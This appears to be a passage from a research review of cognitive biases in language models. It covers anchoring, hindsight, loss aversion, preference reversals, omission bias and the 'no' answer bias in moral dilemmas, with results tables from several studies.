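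The five numbers are not independent guesses, because the model produces each one after seeing the previous ones. The format also encourages a spread where there may be none, although a model can still give the same number five times. GPT-6.1 Sol did so on all 240 questions that required only applying Bayes's rule.

### The same number from two sources

Jhang's study is the most direct test of whether the answer format changes the bias scores of current models. It measures five biases in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3-8B, a small model that answered without reasoning tokens. Jhang published the hypotheses and statistical tests before the main data collection so that the results could not influence the choice of tests.

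The anchoring experiment used 50 questions with known answers, 30 of them from Huang and colleagues' set. Jhang excluded 24 of the 60 questions in that set, mostly because they had no factual answer. The anchors were one and a half times too high or too low. In one condition, the prompt described them as output from a random-number generator, and the model first had to classify the true value as higher or lower. In the other, the prompt attributed the same numbers to a "reliable reference source". The table gives the average logarithmic index for each model.

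| Model | Random number, one estimate | Random number, five estimates | Reliable source, one estimate | Reliable source, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.28 |
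| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 | 0.34 | −0.37 | 0.60 |

The random numbers did not affect the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the same numbers from a reliable source shifted them by almost half the distance between the anchors. If the true value is 100, an index of 0.49 corresponds to estimates of about 122 and 82. Someone who doesn't know the answer should pay attention to a reliable source, so this is not clearly a bias. But it makes the two-step results harder to interpret, because Huang and colleagues' prompts gave no source for the anchor and some of the effect they measured may have been sensible use of a hint.

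The near-zero scores for random numbers don't prove that these models are immune to anchoring, because a random number gives no reason to change an answer a model has already learned. In a trial run without anchors, Jhang classified 80 to 85 per cent of the estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini as answers the models had already learned, and therefore left them out of the planned anchoring tests. This makes GPT-6.1 Sol's index of 0.43 for the reliable source more surprising, because the model probably replaced some correct answers with wrong ones.

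The scores for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B are very uncertain. Each model usually answered each version of a question once, and with anchors so close together, a wild guess can change the score a lot. The 95 per cent interval for Qwen3-8B's score of 0.95 runs from about −0.2 to 2.2. For gpt-oss-120b and random numbers, the interval was −0.9 to 1.0 with one estimate and 0.03 to 0.42 with five. Averaging five estimates seems to have removed much of the noise, so the five-estimate format may have revealed a small effect that was undetectable with one.

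Jhang also cites earlier work by Lou and Sun, in which stronger GPT models remained anchored even when the prompt told them to ignore the number. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), telling models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring slightly, but not significantly. Anchoring can also build up over an exchange, as it did in the simulated price negotiations that Takenami, Huang and colleagues describe in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025). Detecting this build-up requires a test with several turns.

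### Hindsight, base rates, conjunctions and defaults

People who learn an outcome tend to overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. To test for this hindsight bias, Jhang used 90 everyday situations with two possible outcomes each. The model estimated the likelihood of an outcome in one conversation, and in another it was told that the outcome had happened and asked to set this aside and reconstruct its prediction. The reconstructed predictions of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both versions of Gemini were 2 to 4 points lower than their original ones, whereas people's tend to be higher.

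This result depended heavily on the instruction to set the outcome aside. When Jhang removed that instruction but kept the question, the reconstructed prediction rose by 48 points in GPT-6.1 Sol, 50 in gpt-oss-120b and 54 in Qwen3-8B, but by only 4 in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and less than one in Gemini at high effort. Without the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol would seem to have a large hindsight bias, though it may instead have been estimating how likely the outcome was given that it had happened.

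In another condition, the model learned the outcome and then received the original question again, so the right answer was 100 per cent. gpt-oss-120b was off by 7 points on average with one estimate and by 18 with five. No estimate can be above 100, so any spread among the five lowers the average. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was off by 25 points with one estimate and by 21 with five.

The base-rate experiment used new problems like the one about the blue and green cabs. All the models were almost exactly right whether the prompt gave percentages or counts out of 10,000, so changing the format had no bias to reduce. Asking for five estimates made Claude Sonnet 5.5 worse by about 1 point and Qwen3-8B worse by 0.6 points.

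For the conjunction fallacy, Jhang wrote 20 Linda-style descriptions of people, including the one about Tomasz, and 15 pairs of events. Models gave probabilities for the single statements and their combinations, either in four separate conversations or together in one answer. On the descriptions of people, gpt-oss-120b rated the conjunction an average of 9.6 points above its less likely part in separate conversations, and Qwen3-8B rated it 13.0 points above. When they rated the statements together, they put the conjunction 7.8 and 2.8 points below that part, as the rules of probability require. The other models rated the conjunction at most 0.1 points above its less likely part on average in either version, but they too rated it lower relative to that part when they saw the statements together.

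These results are evidence against one kind of misreading. Dev, the imaginary respondent in the Linda section, reads "bank teller" as excluding feminists when he sees both statements, so he would appear to break the rule more often when rating them together. The models broke it less often. Seeing the statements side by side may have made the rule easier to notice, but the joint version also let the model adjust each answer to the previous ones, and Jhang's design can't separate these two explanations.

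In the last experiment, models estimated the probability that one of two options was better for a person facing an everyday decision. People tend to prefer what they already have or what someone has preselected for them. Jhang labelled one option as the current state or as the default, and told the model that the label had been assigned at random. The labels changed the estimates by less than 2 points on average in every model. Advice from an independent adviser who had looked at the person's circumstances changed the estimates by 50 to 72 points. As with anchors, most models took the source of the information into account. Real defaults are rarely random, though, and a model may treat one as an implied recommendation if the prompt doesn't rule this out.

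### Eleven of 45 planned tests

After a trial run, Jhang dropped the tests that had proved uninformative or too weak and planned 45 for these experiments, none of them on Qwen3-8B. The plan set the smallest effect worth noticing at 5 percentage points for most tests and 0.10 for the anchoring index. Only 11 tests were confirmed, and only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum set for it.

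| What the tests asked | Planned | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the bias appear when the model gives one number? | 18 | 0 |
| Does asking for five weighted estimates change the score? | 21 | 5 |
| Are conjunctions rated relatively higher in separate conversations than together? | 4 | 4 |
| Does removing the instruction to set the outcome aside raise the estimate? | 2 | 2 |

All five confirmed effects of the five-estimate format were in the hindsight experiment. Four were between 0.9 and 4.5 points, and the fifth was the increase in gpt-oss-120b's error. Only three of the 45 tests concerned anchoring, and none confirmed an effect. Asking these models for one number or five seems to matter little, at least on these questions. The information in the prompt about a number or an outcome matters far more.

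Failing to confirm an effect does not prove that there is none. For example, gpt-oss-120b's preference for the default was 1.5 points, with an interval from −3.2 to 6.6, so an effect of 5 points is still possible. Jhang worked alone and wrote many of the questions. The companies' own instructions to the models, their sampling settings and the exact model versions were only partly visible. On one day, the published settings for GPT-6.1 Sol switched between two versions within minutes. The commercial models could also reason before answering in either format, which may be one cause of the small differences, but nobody outside the companies can see how much they did.

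Jhang's later experiments, with four models that answered without reasoning tokens, support that explanation. On probability problems, the models' average error was 5.1 points when they gave one number, 7.8 when they gave several estimates, and 10.5 when they also gave weights. It was only 0.8 when they wrote out a short calculation before giving one number. Averaging the same replies with or without the weights changed the error by only 0.05 points, so the added error came from asking for weights, not from using them in the average.

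In another of these experiments, the models answered on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100. The share of replies containing a percentage copied from the problem fell from 31 per cent to 1 per cent, perhaps because fewer of those numbers fitted on the shorter scale. The average error nevertheless rose by about 7 points.

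## Gains and losses: rating outcomes or choosing between gambles

There is no correct answer to how good it would feel to win £10, or how much a chance of winning it is worth, so tests of how people and models value gains and losses can only compare one answer with another. Those answers may be ratings, prices or choices.

### Prospect theory and loss aversion

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, is the best-known account of how people make risky choices. It holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from their current position, and that its subjective value $v$ depends on its size $x$ like this:

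$$v(x) = x^{\alpha} \text{ for gains}, \qquad v(x) = -\lambda\,(-x)^{\alpha} \text{ for losses}$$

An exponent α below 1 makes the curve flatten as amounts grow. Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 in 1992, which makes winning £10 worth about 1.8 times as much as winning £5. Because the curve flattens for both gains and losses, people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble on a larger one, but would rather risk a larger loss than accept a smaller sure one. The answers to the disease problem followed this pattern.

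The parameter λ measures loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The classic 1992 estimate was 2.25, and a 2024 meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues put it at about 1.96. Suppose you lose £10 if a coin lands tails. With λ at 2.25 and α at 0.88, the toss is worth taking only if heads pays at least about £25, ignoring the theory's separate adjustment for probabilities. If λ is 1, any prize above £10 is enough.

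### How people's preferences change with the question

In the early 1970s, Lichtenstein and Slovic had people choose between two bets and then state what each was worth to them on its own. Many people chose the bet with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the larger prize. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) explains how to compare the two kinds of answer, using a sure $14 and a one-in-two chance of $30. Someone who says the gamble is worth $16 to them should choose it over the $14, so taking the $14 would be a preference reversal.

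*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) includes one prompt in which the model states the most it would pay to play a gamble and another in which it picks gamble A or B. Only the first prompt gives the model a starting capital of $100, so the two differ in more than the answer format.

Seeing options side by side can also reverse a preference. An experiment by Hsee used two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. When each person saw only one dictionary, the undamaged one got higher offers, but people who saw both offered more for the larger one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another number to compare it with.

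The same people can weigh losses differently when they rate outcomes and when they choose between gambles. Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016), in *Models of Affective Decision Making*, analysed data from 56 volunteers who rated how they would feel about winning or losing between 20p and £12, and who also chose between 50–50 gambles and sure amounts. Their ratings flattened quickly as the amounts grew, with an exponent of about 0.5, and losses affected the ratings no more than equal gains did. But they were loss-averse when choosing, giving losses more weight than gains.

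### Rating outcomes alone or together

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, adapted this experiment for ten models. Nine were chat models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The tenth, Llama 3.1 405B, was a base model, which is trained to predict text but not further trained to act as an assistant. A typical prompt told the model that it would pick one of two shapes at random, with a 50 per cent chance of winning £5 and a 50 per cent chance of winning nothing. The model then rated how it would feel if it won, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). Marks and Vollberg treat these ratings as a record of how a model translates money into words about feelings, not as evidence that it feels anything.

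The researchers collected ratings under three conditions. In the first, each prompt asked about one outcome. In the second, each prompt also included the earlier questions and the model's answers. In the third, a single prompt listed all 40 outcomes and the model returned 40 numbers. The researchers tested GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 under all three conditions, with 30 runs in each, and tested the other models only under the first.

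Marks and Vollberg fitted a curve of the form $\beta x^{\rho}$ to the ratings, separately for gains and losses, where β is the size of the rating at £1 and ρ plays the same role as α above. When the chat models rated outcomes alone, every ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37, so their ratings depended much less on the size of the win or loss than people's do. GPT-4o mini was the most extreme, rating every win at roughly +48 and every loss at roughly −30.

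The chat models also generally rated gains more strongly than losses of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of £6 to £12 an average rating of 50, the top of the scale, but rated equal losses only about −26. β was larger for gains than for losses in eight of the nine chat models. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, still rated gains more strongly than losses above about £2. Marks and Vollberg call this pattern "silicon gain amplification".

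The ratings changed when the models could compare outcomes. The table gives the ratings that the fitted curves imply for two amounts.

| Model and condition | Win £1 | Win £10 | Lose £1 | Lose £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, each outcome alone | 18 | 29 | −15 | −23 |
| Kimi K2.5, earlier ratings in view | 11 | 40 | −12 | −42 |
| Kimi K2.5, all outcomes together | 5 | 42 | −6 | −44 |
| GPT-5 nano, each outcome alone | 27 | 39 | −23 | −34 |
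| GPT-5 nano, earlier ratings in view | 21 | 46 | −16 | −46 |
| GPT-5 nano, all outcomes together | 2 | 15 | −2 | −15 |

When Kimi rated each outcome alone, it scored a £10 win 1.6 times as high as a £1 win. When it rated them all together, the ratio was about 9, nearly proportional to the money. Rating the outcomes together also changed how both models weighted gains and losses. GPT-5 nano no longer gave more weight to gains, and Kimi now gave slightly more weight to losses.

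GPT-5 nano's line is nearly straight because, in 25 of its 30 runs, the model returned the amount itself, rounded to a whole number, so that winning £12 got 12 and losing £12 got −12. This is a sensible way to fill in a list of 40 numbers quickly, and it may have little to do with how the model values money. Listing everything in one prompt also changes the answer format from a single rating to a bare list. The condition with earlier ratings in view is better evidence that comparison matters, because the model still rated one outcome at a time. The curves straightened only partly in that condition, and the average combines very different runs. Some runs gave nearly straight lines, and others gave almost the same rating to every win.

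That middle condition is also the closest to the human experiment, in which people rated outcomes one after another and could remember their earlier answers. In that condition, the two models' exponents ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, around the human value of about 0.5, and Kimi's ratings of gains and losses did not differ significantly. Part of the difference between models and people that Marks and Vollberg report may therefore arise because the models rated each outcome in isolation and the people did not.

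The rating scale may also distort the results. Ratings can't go above 50, so a model that rates a small win 40 has little room to rate a large one higher. Marks and Vollberg did not repeat the experiment with an unlimited scale, but they point out that a limit of 50 in both directions would not by itself make gains outweigh losses.

The pattern also appeared when the models rated how they would feel if they found they owned a stock that had risen or fallen by a given percentage. Gains outweighed losses when Kimi and GPT-5 nano rated each stock alone, but not in the other two conditions. The base model, which the researchers tested earlier with a slightly different prompt, rated a £5 win at about 41 and a £5 loss at about −32. This suggests that training a model to be an agreeable assistant doesn't fully explain the pattern. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models may have picked up the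 imbalance from human writing, in which positive words are more common than negative ones.

### Choosing between gambles

The same models also chose between a 50–50 gamble and a sure amount, 90 times per run when each choice had its own prompt. Some gambles offered a gain or nothing, some a loss or nothing, and some a gain or a loss, with £0 as the sure amount. Only the last kind can reveal loss aversion, because the others don't combine a possible gain with a possible loss.

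Estimates of the loss-aversion parameter λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, far below the human estimate of 2.25. This range exaggerates the differences between models, since seven of the nine were between 1.03 and 1.19. The lowest estimate was for GPT-4o mini, which gambled on 54 per cent of the trials where the gamble was worth less than the sure amount. The highest was for Llama 4 Maverick, whose choices no version of prospect theory fitted well. The fitted curves for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 imply that either would accept a coin toss that risked £10 if it could win about £11.

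Most of the models followed expected value, the average amount an option would pay if repeated many times. GPT-5 nano took the gamble on 99.9 per cent of the trials where the gamble had the higher expected value and on 0.2 per cent of those where it had the lower. Such consistency makes λ hard to estimate, because a model that rejects every gamble whose gain equals its loss and accepts every gamble whose gain is larger fits any λ slightly above 1. Marks and Vollberg therefore do not interpret λ when their fitted statistical model predicts at least 98 per cent of the choices. This rule excluded five of the six conditions in the stock-trading version.

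Other studies also find weak or unstable loss aversion. Binz and Schulz had earlier tested GPT-3's choices for prospect-theory biases. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the Qwen3 models that generate reasoning tokens had a λ of about 1. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found that the theory described only some models' choices, and that λ was above 1 for some of those models and below 1 for others.

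These results matter to anyone who lets a model make financial decisions, as customers of the trading platform Robinhood can now do. An agent that follows expected value would accept bets that a loss-averse customer would refuse. The ratings would be a poor way to predict this behaviour. A choice model built from each run's ratings did not reliably explain the choices better than the amounts of money did, whereas Charpentier and colleagues found that people's feelings predicted their choices better than the amounts did.

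### Does the model show loss aversion?

Whether a model weighs losses more heavily than gains depends on the format of the test. Kimi K2.5's ratings gave gains more weight than losses when it rated each outcome alone, about equal weight when it could see its earlier answers, and slightly less weight when it rated the outcomes together. Its choices between gambles showed weak loss aversion, which also varied with the format, as λ rose from 1.07 when each gamble had its own prompt to 1.28 when one prompt listed them all. None of these results is more correct than the others, because nothing besides Kimi's answers determines how much it values £10.

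People are inconsistent across formats too, so it may seem unfair to hold this against models. Preference reversals and Charpentier and colleagues' results show that a person's λ depends on the task. Marks and Vollberg cite evidence that people can even feel small gains more strongly than small losses. Many psychologists conclude that people construct preferences while answering instead of recalling existing ones, and the same may be true of models.

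This reply makes the format more important. The human λ of 2.25 comes from choices, so it is a benchmark for choices, not ratings. The models were also inconsistent in a different way from people. People show loss aversion when they have to weigh a gain against a loss, but not when they rate the two separately. The models gave gains more weight than losses in separate ratings, and comparing the two mostly removed that imbalance. None of the nine chat models clearly showed the human pattern of rating gains and losses equally and then avoiding losses when choosing.

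### Estimating before choosing

Adding a question before the choice can eliminate a bias. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, tested whether models prefer an option because it used to be the better of two. They used eight slot machines with average payouts from $15 to $36, in steps of $3. During 20 learning rounds, the machines always appeared in the same four pairs, so the $18 machine was the better of its pair and the $21 machine was the worse of its pair. The model then chose between the machines in every possible pair. The prompt contained all the earlier payouts, so the model could choose correctly by calculating the averages.

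GPT-4 Turbo nevertheless chose the $21 machine over the $18 one in only 17 per cent of 30 runs. People tend to make the same mistake. The researchers then varied the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine | Llama 2 70B chose the $21 machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 50% |
| Rate your feelings about each machine from 1 to 7 | 30% | 60% |
| Estimate each machine's expected payout in dollars | 97% | 80% |
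| State how much more or less each machine paid than its partner | 3% | 13% |

Estimating the payouts first almost eliminated the bias. Rating feelings first made little difference, so writing something before choosing was not enough. The feelings ratings themselves favoured machines that had been the better of their pair. In an earlier human study, asking for the same estimates reduced the bias but did not remove it. A test that tells a model to choose without explaining therefore measures a bias that one extra question can almost remove.

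Spelling out the comparisons made the bias worse, whereas comparison made ratings more proportional in Marks and Vollberg's experiment. The results probably differ because the rating prompt listed all the amounts together, while the slot-machine prompt compared each payout with only one other.

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) found the same result in a larger study, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, which tested four models on five slot-machine tasks. When the prompt spelled out the comparisons, the share of correct choices rose from 75 to 82 per cent during learning but fell from 77 to 73 per cent when the machines appeared in new pairs. The models showed a significant bias in four of the five tasks with the comparisons and in two without them. Gemma 7B, a base model, was also biased with the comparisons.

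### What models endorse and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from choices. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares the two in GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It uses 23 general questions about matters such as risk, fairness and cooperation, each with ten paraphrases, and 124 concrete scenarios that test the same principles. Its main measure, deviation, is the difference between how often a model endorses a principle in general and how often it follows the principle in a scenario. If a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 general questions and follows it in 5 of 10 scenarios, the deviation is |0.50 − 0.82|, or 0.32.

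The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini. On questions about risk, it was 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini. In one pair of risk scenarios, both versions offered a choice between $50 for sure and a 50 per cent chance of $100, and the second added that most players had recently chosen the gamble.

These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. Like Huang and colleagues' anchoring score, the measure ignores the direction of a difference, so chance variation can only increase it. Some general questions also don't ask for the model's own preference. One asked whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and GPT-4.1 said yes. It then chose the more attractive partner when the prompt called it Peter, but the better-paid one when the prompt called it Kate. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a departure from the stated principle, but believing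 that people generally do something doesn't commit anyone to doing it.

Preferences inferred from choices also depend on wording. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used models' choices to calculate how much the models would pay for particular features of an option, and the estimates varied widely when the researchers paraphrased the questions.

Gu and colleagues could not include Claude in their comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions, even though the prompt demanded a choice. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when neutral answers are allowed. They had 24 models choose between two values at a time, such as truthfulness and privacy, and then between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflicted. They ranked 16 values from each set of answers and calculated how well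 the two rankings agreed.

The correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2 with forced choices in both parts. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the general questions. The researchers left these neutral answers out of the ranking, which therefore used only comparisons in which the model picked one of the two alternatives. As with the Linda problem, the forced choices did not show how strong each preference was.

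When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models. Some models then answered almost every dilemma neutrally, leaving too few choices to rank 16 values reliably. A correlation near zero in that condition could mean that a model's choices contradict its stated values, or only that it seldom made a choice.

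## Moral dilemmas: what a yes or no contains

Mahajan and colleagues gave models dilemmas with two actions to choose between. Many tests of moral judgment describe only one action and ask whether to take it, so the answer is yes or no. The best-known example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

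*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o and o1-mini, an OpenAI model that generates reasoning tokens, were each asked every question 1,000 times.

| | Yes | No | Evasive answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever? GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Pull the lever? o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Push the man? GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
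| Push the man? o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Utilitarians judge an action by its total consequences, so o1-mini looks like the more utilitarian model. A model with a general preference for acting or for saying yes would look utilitarian too, because in both stories saving more lives means doing something and answering "yes". The stories clearly mattered, since o1-mini said yes to the lever more than twice as often as to the push. But the figures can't show how much of the 58-point gap between the models on the lever question comes from their views about saving lives.

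Psychologists have the same problem when they test people. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites Gawronski and colleagues' criticism that the classic dilemmas can't measure a general preference for acting or not acting. They proposed a statistical model that estimates this preference separately from sensitivity to consequences and to moral rules. Other researchers have since pointed out limits of that model too.

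### Acting and not acting

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, give the example of an adviser who would let an operation go ahead if a hospital had already scheduled it, but would not arrange it otherwise. The patient's condition and the risks are the same in both cases.

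Whether this is a bias depends on the standard. Some philosophers hold that killing is worse than letting die, and someone who agrees can refuse to act in many dilemmas without contradicting themselves. Researchers who measure omission bias apply a stricter standard, under which a choice between two outcomes should not depend on which one would happen by default.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people by this standard. In their first study, they gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The models either gave advice or answered as a participant would. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, 13 of the dilemmas set the greater good against a moral rule, for example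 in a decision about assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, which set self-interest against the good of a group, for example in a decision about saving water in a drought.

In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and more often than people did. They preferred inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, so a simple respect for rules doesn't explain the result.

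Omission bias may also explain most of why the models seemed more altruistic than people in the collective action problems. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates their job, which helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or not. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25 per cent of the time on average when it meant leaving things as they were, such as staying in the job.

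### The pull towards "no"

Cheung and colleagues' second study had 474 participants (490 in the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*). It reworded the questions so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings while the choice itself stayed the same. The omission bias appeared again. Most of the models also showed a bias that people did not. They tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so their decision or advice could reverse when the wording did. In the preprint, GPT-4o is the exception.

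A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. Suppose you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. Someone who answers "no" to "Do you leave the meeting to help?" and "no" to "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" has recommended both staying and leaving. Answers to the two wordings differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models.

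Someone could defend omission bias by arguing that causing harm is worse than allowing it, but no ethical theory justifies giving inconsistent answers because of a preference for the word "no".

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of both biases. The version Meta fine-tuned (trained further) for use as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The base version did not, and neither did Centaur, which researchers fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use. The comparison is persuasive only if the base version's answers also depended on the dilemmas, because a model that answered at random would show neither bias. The study didn't examine whether the biased advice changes what users do.

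### An injured deer

A single question can't reveal omission bias, because a model that declines to act may simply prefer the outcome that follows. Lee and colleagues therefore wrote two versions of each of their 218 scenarios. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering, and a friend in the car knows how to put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's approval, and the model must choose whether to have the friend put the deer down. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the model must choose whether to stop the friend.

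If the model thinks the deer should die quickly, it should answer "yes" and then "no". If it thinks the deer should live, it should answer "no" and then "yes". If it answers "no" both times, it does nothing in either version, and the deer lives in one and dies in the other. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as action bias.

| Model | Omission bias (no, no) | Action bias (yes, yes) | Consistent |
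|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Across the eight models in the main experiment, omission bias ranged from 6 to 55 per cent. In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model showed less of it. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate but was inconsistent more often than Llama 3.1 70B, because it often chose to act in both versions. A study that counted only the "no, no" answers would have ranked it as the most reliable of the eight.

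The rates also depend on how the researchers selected the scenarios. They started with 657 pairs and had GPT-4.1 mini answer each one five times, each time as a follower of a different moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. They kept a scenario only if the answers under one theory consistently favoured one outcome and the answers under another consistently favoured the opposite. The average rate of omission bias was 30 per cent on the scenarios they kept and about 12 per cent on a sample of those they discarded. Models thus show the bias mainly on contested questions, and 30 per cent overstates how often it would appear in an ordinary mixture of moral questions.

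Lee and colleagues then tried four prompts meant to reduce omission bias. Telling the model to think step by step lowered its average rate from 30 to 14 per cent but raised action bias from 6 to 14 per cent. For Gemma 3 27B, omission bias fell by 26 points while consistent answers rose by only 7, because most of the change was from never acting to always acting. Having the model state a moral principle first lowered the average rate to 21 per cent. The other two prompts made the bias worse. The rate rose to 57 per cent when one of them told the model to give a tentative answer, imagine the situation with the default reversed, and then answer again. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models first favoured inaction and then used the later steps to justify it.

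The design has a weakness that matters for the "no" bias. In both versions of every scenario, "no" is the answer that means doing nothing. A model that avoids acting and a model that just likes the word "no" will therefore give the same two answers. Two more questions about the deer, which the benchmark does not include, would tell them apart:

| Situation | Question | Wants the deer to die quickly | Always avoids acting | Always says "no" |
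|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend is waiting | Will you have your friend put the deer down? | Yes | No | No |
| Friend is waiting | Will you leave the deer as it is? | No | Yes | No |
| Friend is about to act | Will you stop your friend? | No | No | No |
| Friend is about to act | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | Yes | No |

The benchmark includes only the first and third rows, where the last two columns are identical, so some of the omission bias that Lee and colleagues report could be the bias towards answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues found. The two biases need separate tests, and the bias towards "no" may have more than one cause.

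### Separating the verdict from the word

When a prompt ends "Do you approve? Answer yes or no", a model that answers "yes" gives a favourable verdict, produces a particular word, and picks the option printed first. If its answers don't reverse when the question changes to "Do you oppose?", any of these could be the cause.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied them independently. The study used 20 dilemmas from Cheung and colleagues' materials, one of them adapted. Each dilemma offers a cost–benefit course (harming someone or breaking a moral rule for the greater good) and a rule course (keeping to the rule). Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million calls. Each call was a new conversation at temperature 1. The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some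 models refused to answer the two about a vet.

For each dilemma, let $p_+$ be the probability that the model endorses the cost–benefit course when doing so requires the answer "yes" ("Do you approve?"). Let $p_-$ be the probability that it endorses the same course when doing so requires "no" ("Do you oppose?"). Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The first number, $z$, estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against the cost–benefit course) to 1 (always for it). The second, $b$, measures the bias due to the answer format. It is positive if the model favours "yes" and negative if it favours "no".

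Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" in 30 per cent of runs and "no" to "Do you oppose?" in 90 per cent. Its endorsement is 0.3 when it requires "yes" and 0.9 when it requires "no", so

$$z = 0.3 + 0.9 - 1 = 0.2, \qquad b = 0.3 - 0.9 = -0.6$$

The model slightly favours the cost–benefit option and strongly favours the word "no". A researcher would have concluded from the first question alone that the model rejects this option, and from the second alone that the model firmly supports it.

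An easy mistake is to measure the bias by subtracting one question's "yes" rate from the other's. Here the rates are 30 per cent for "approve" and 10 per cent for "oppose", and the difference of 0.2 is again the model's stance.

A model that answers "no" to everything has $p_+ = 0$ and $p_- = 1$, so $z$ is 0 and $b$ is −1. We can't infer the model's view from these answers, so the zero does not show that it is undecided.

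### Reversing the printed order

The value of $b$ still mixes the pull of the word with the pull of its position, because in "Answer yes or no" the word "no" always comes last. Huang repeated every question with "Answer no or yes". If $d_1$ is the bias with "yes" printed first and $d_2$ is the bias with "no" printed first, then

$$b_{\text{word}} = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{2}$$

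Reversing the order of the answers changes the sign of a position preference but not of a word preference, so averaging the results from the two orders leaves the word preference, and subtracting one from the other leaves the position preference.

With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest bias in the study, −0.91 when "yes" was printed first. A preference for the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the last option accounted for −0.21. When "no" is printed first, the two preferences favor opposite answers, which implies a bias of −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49.

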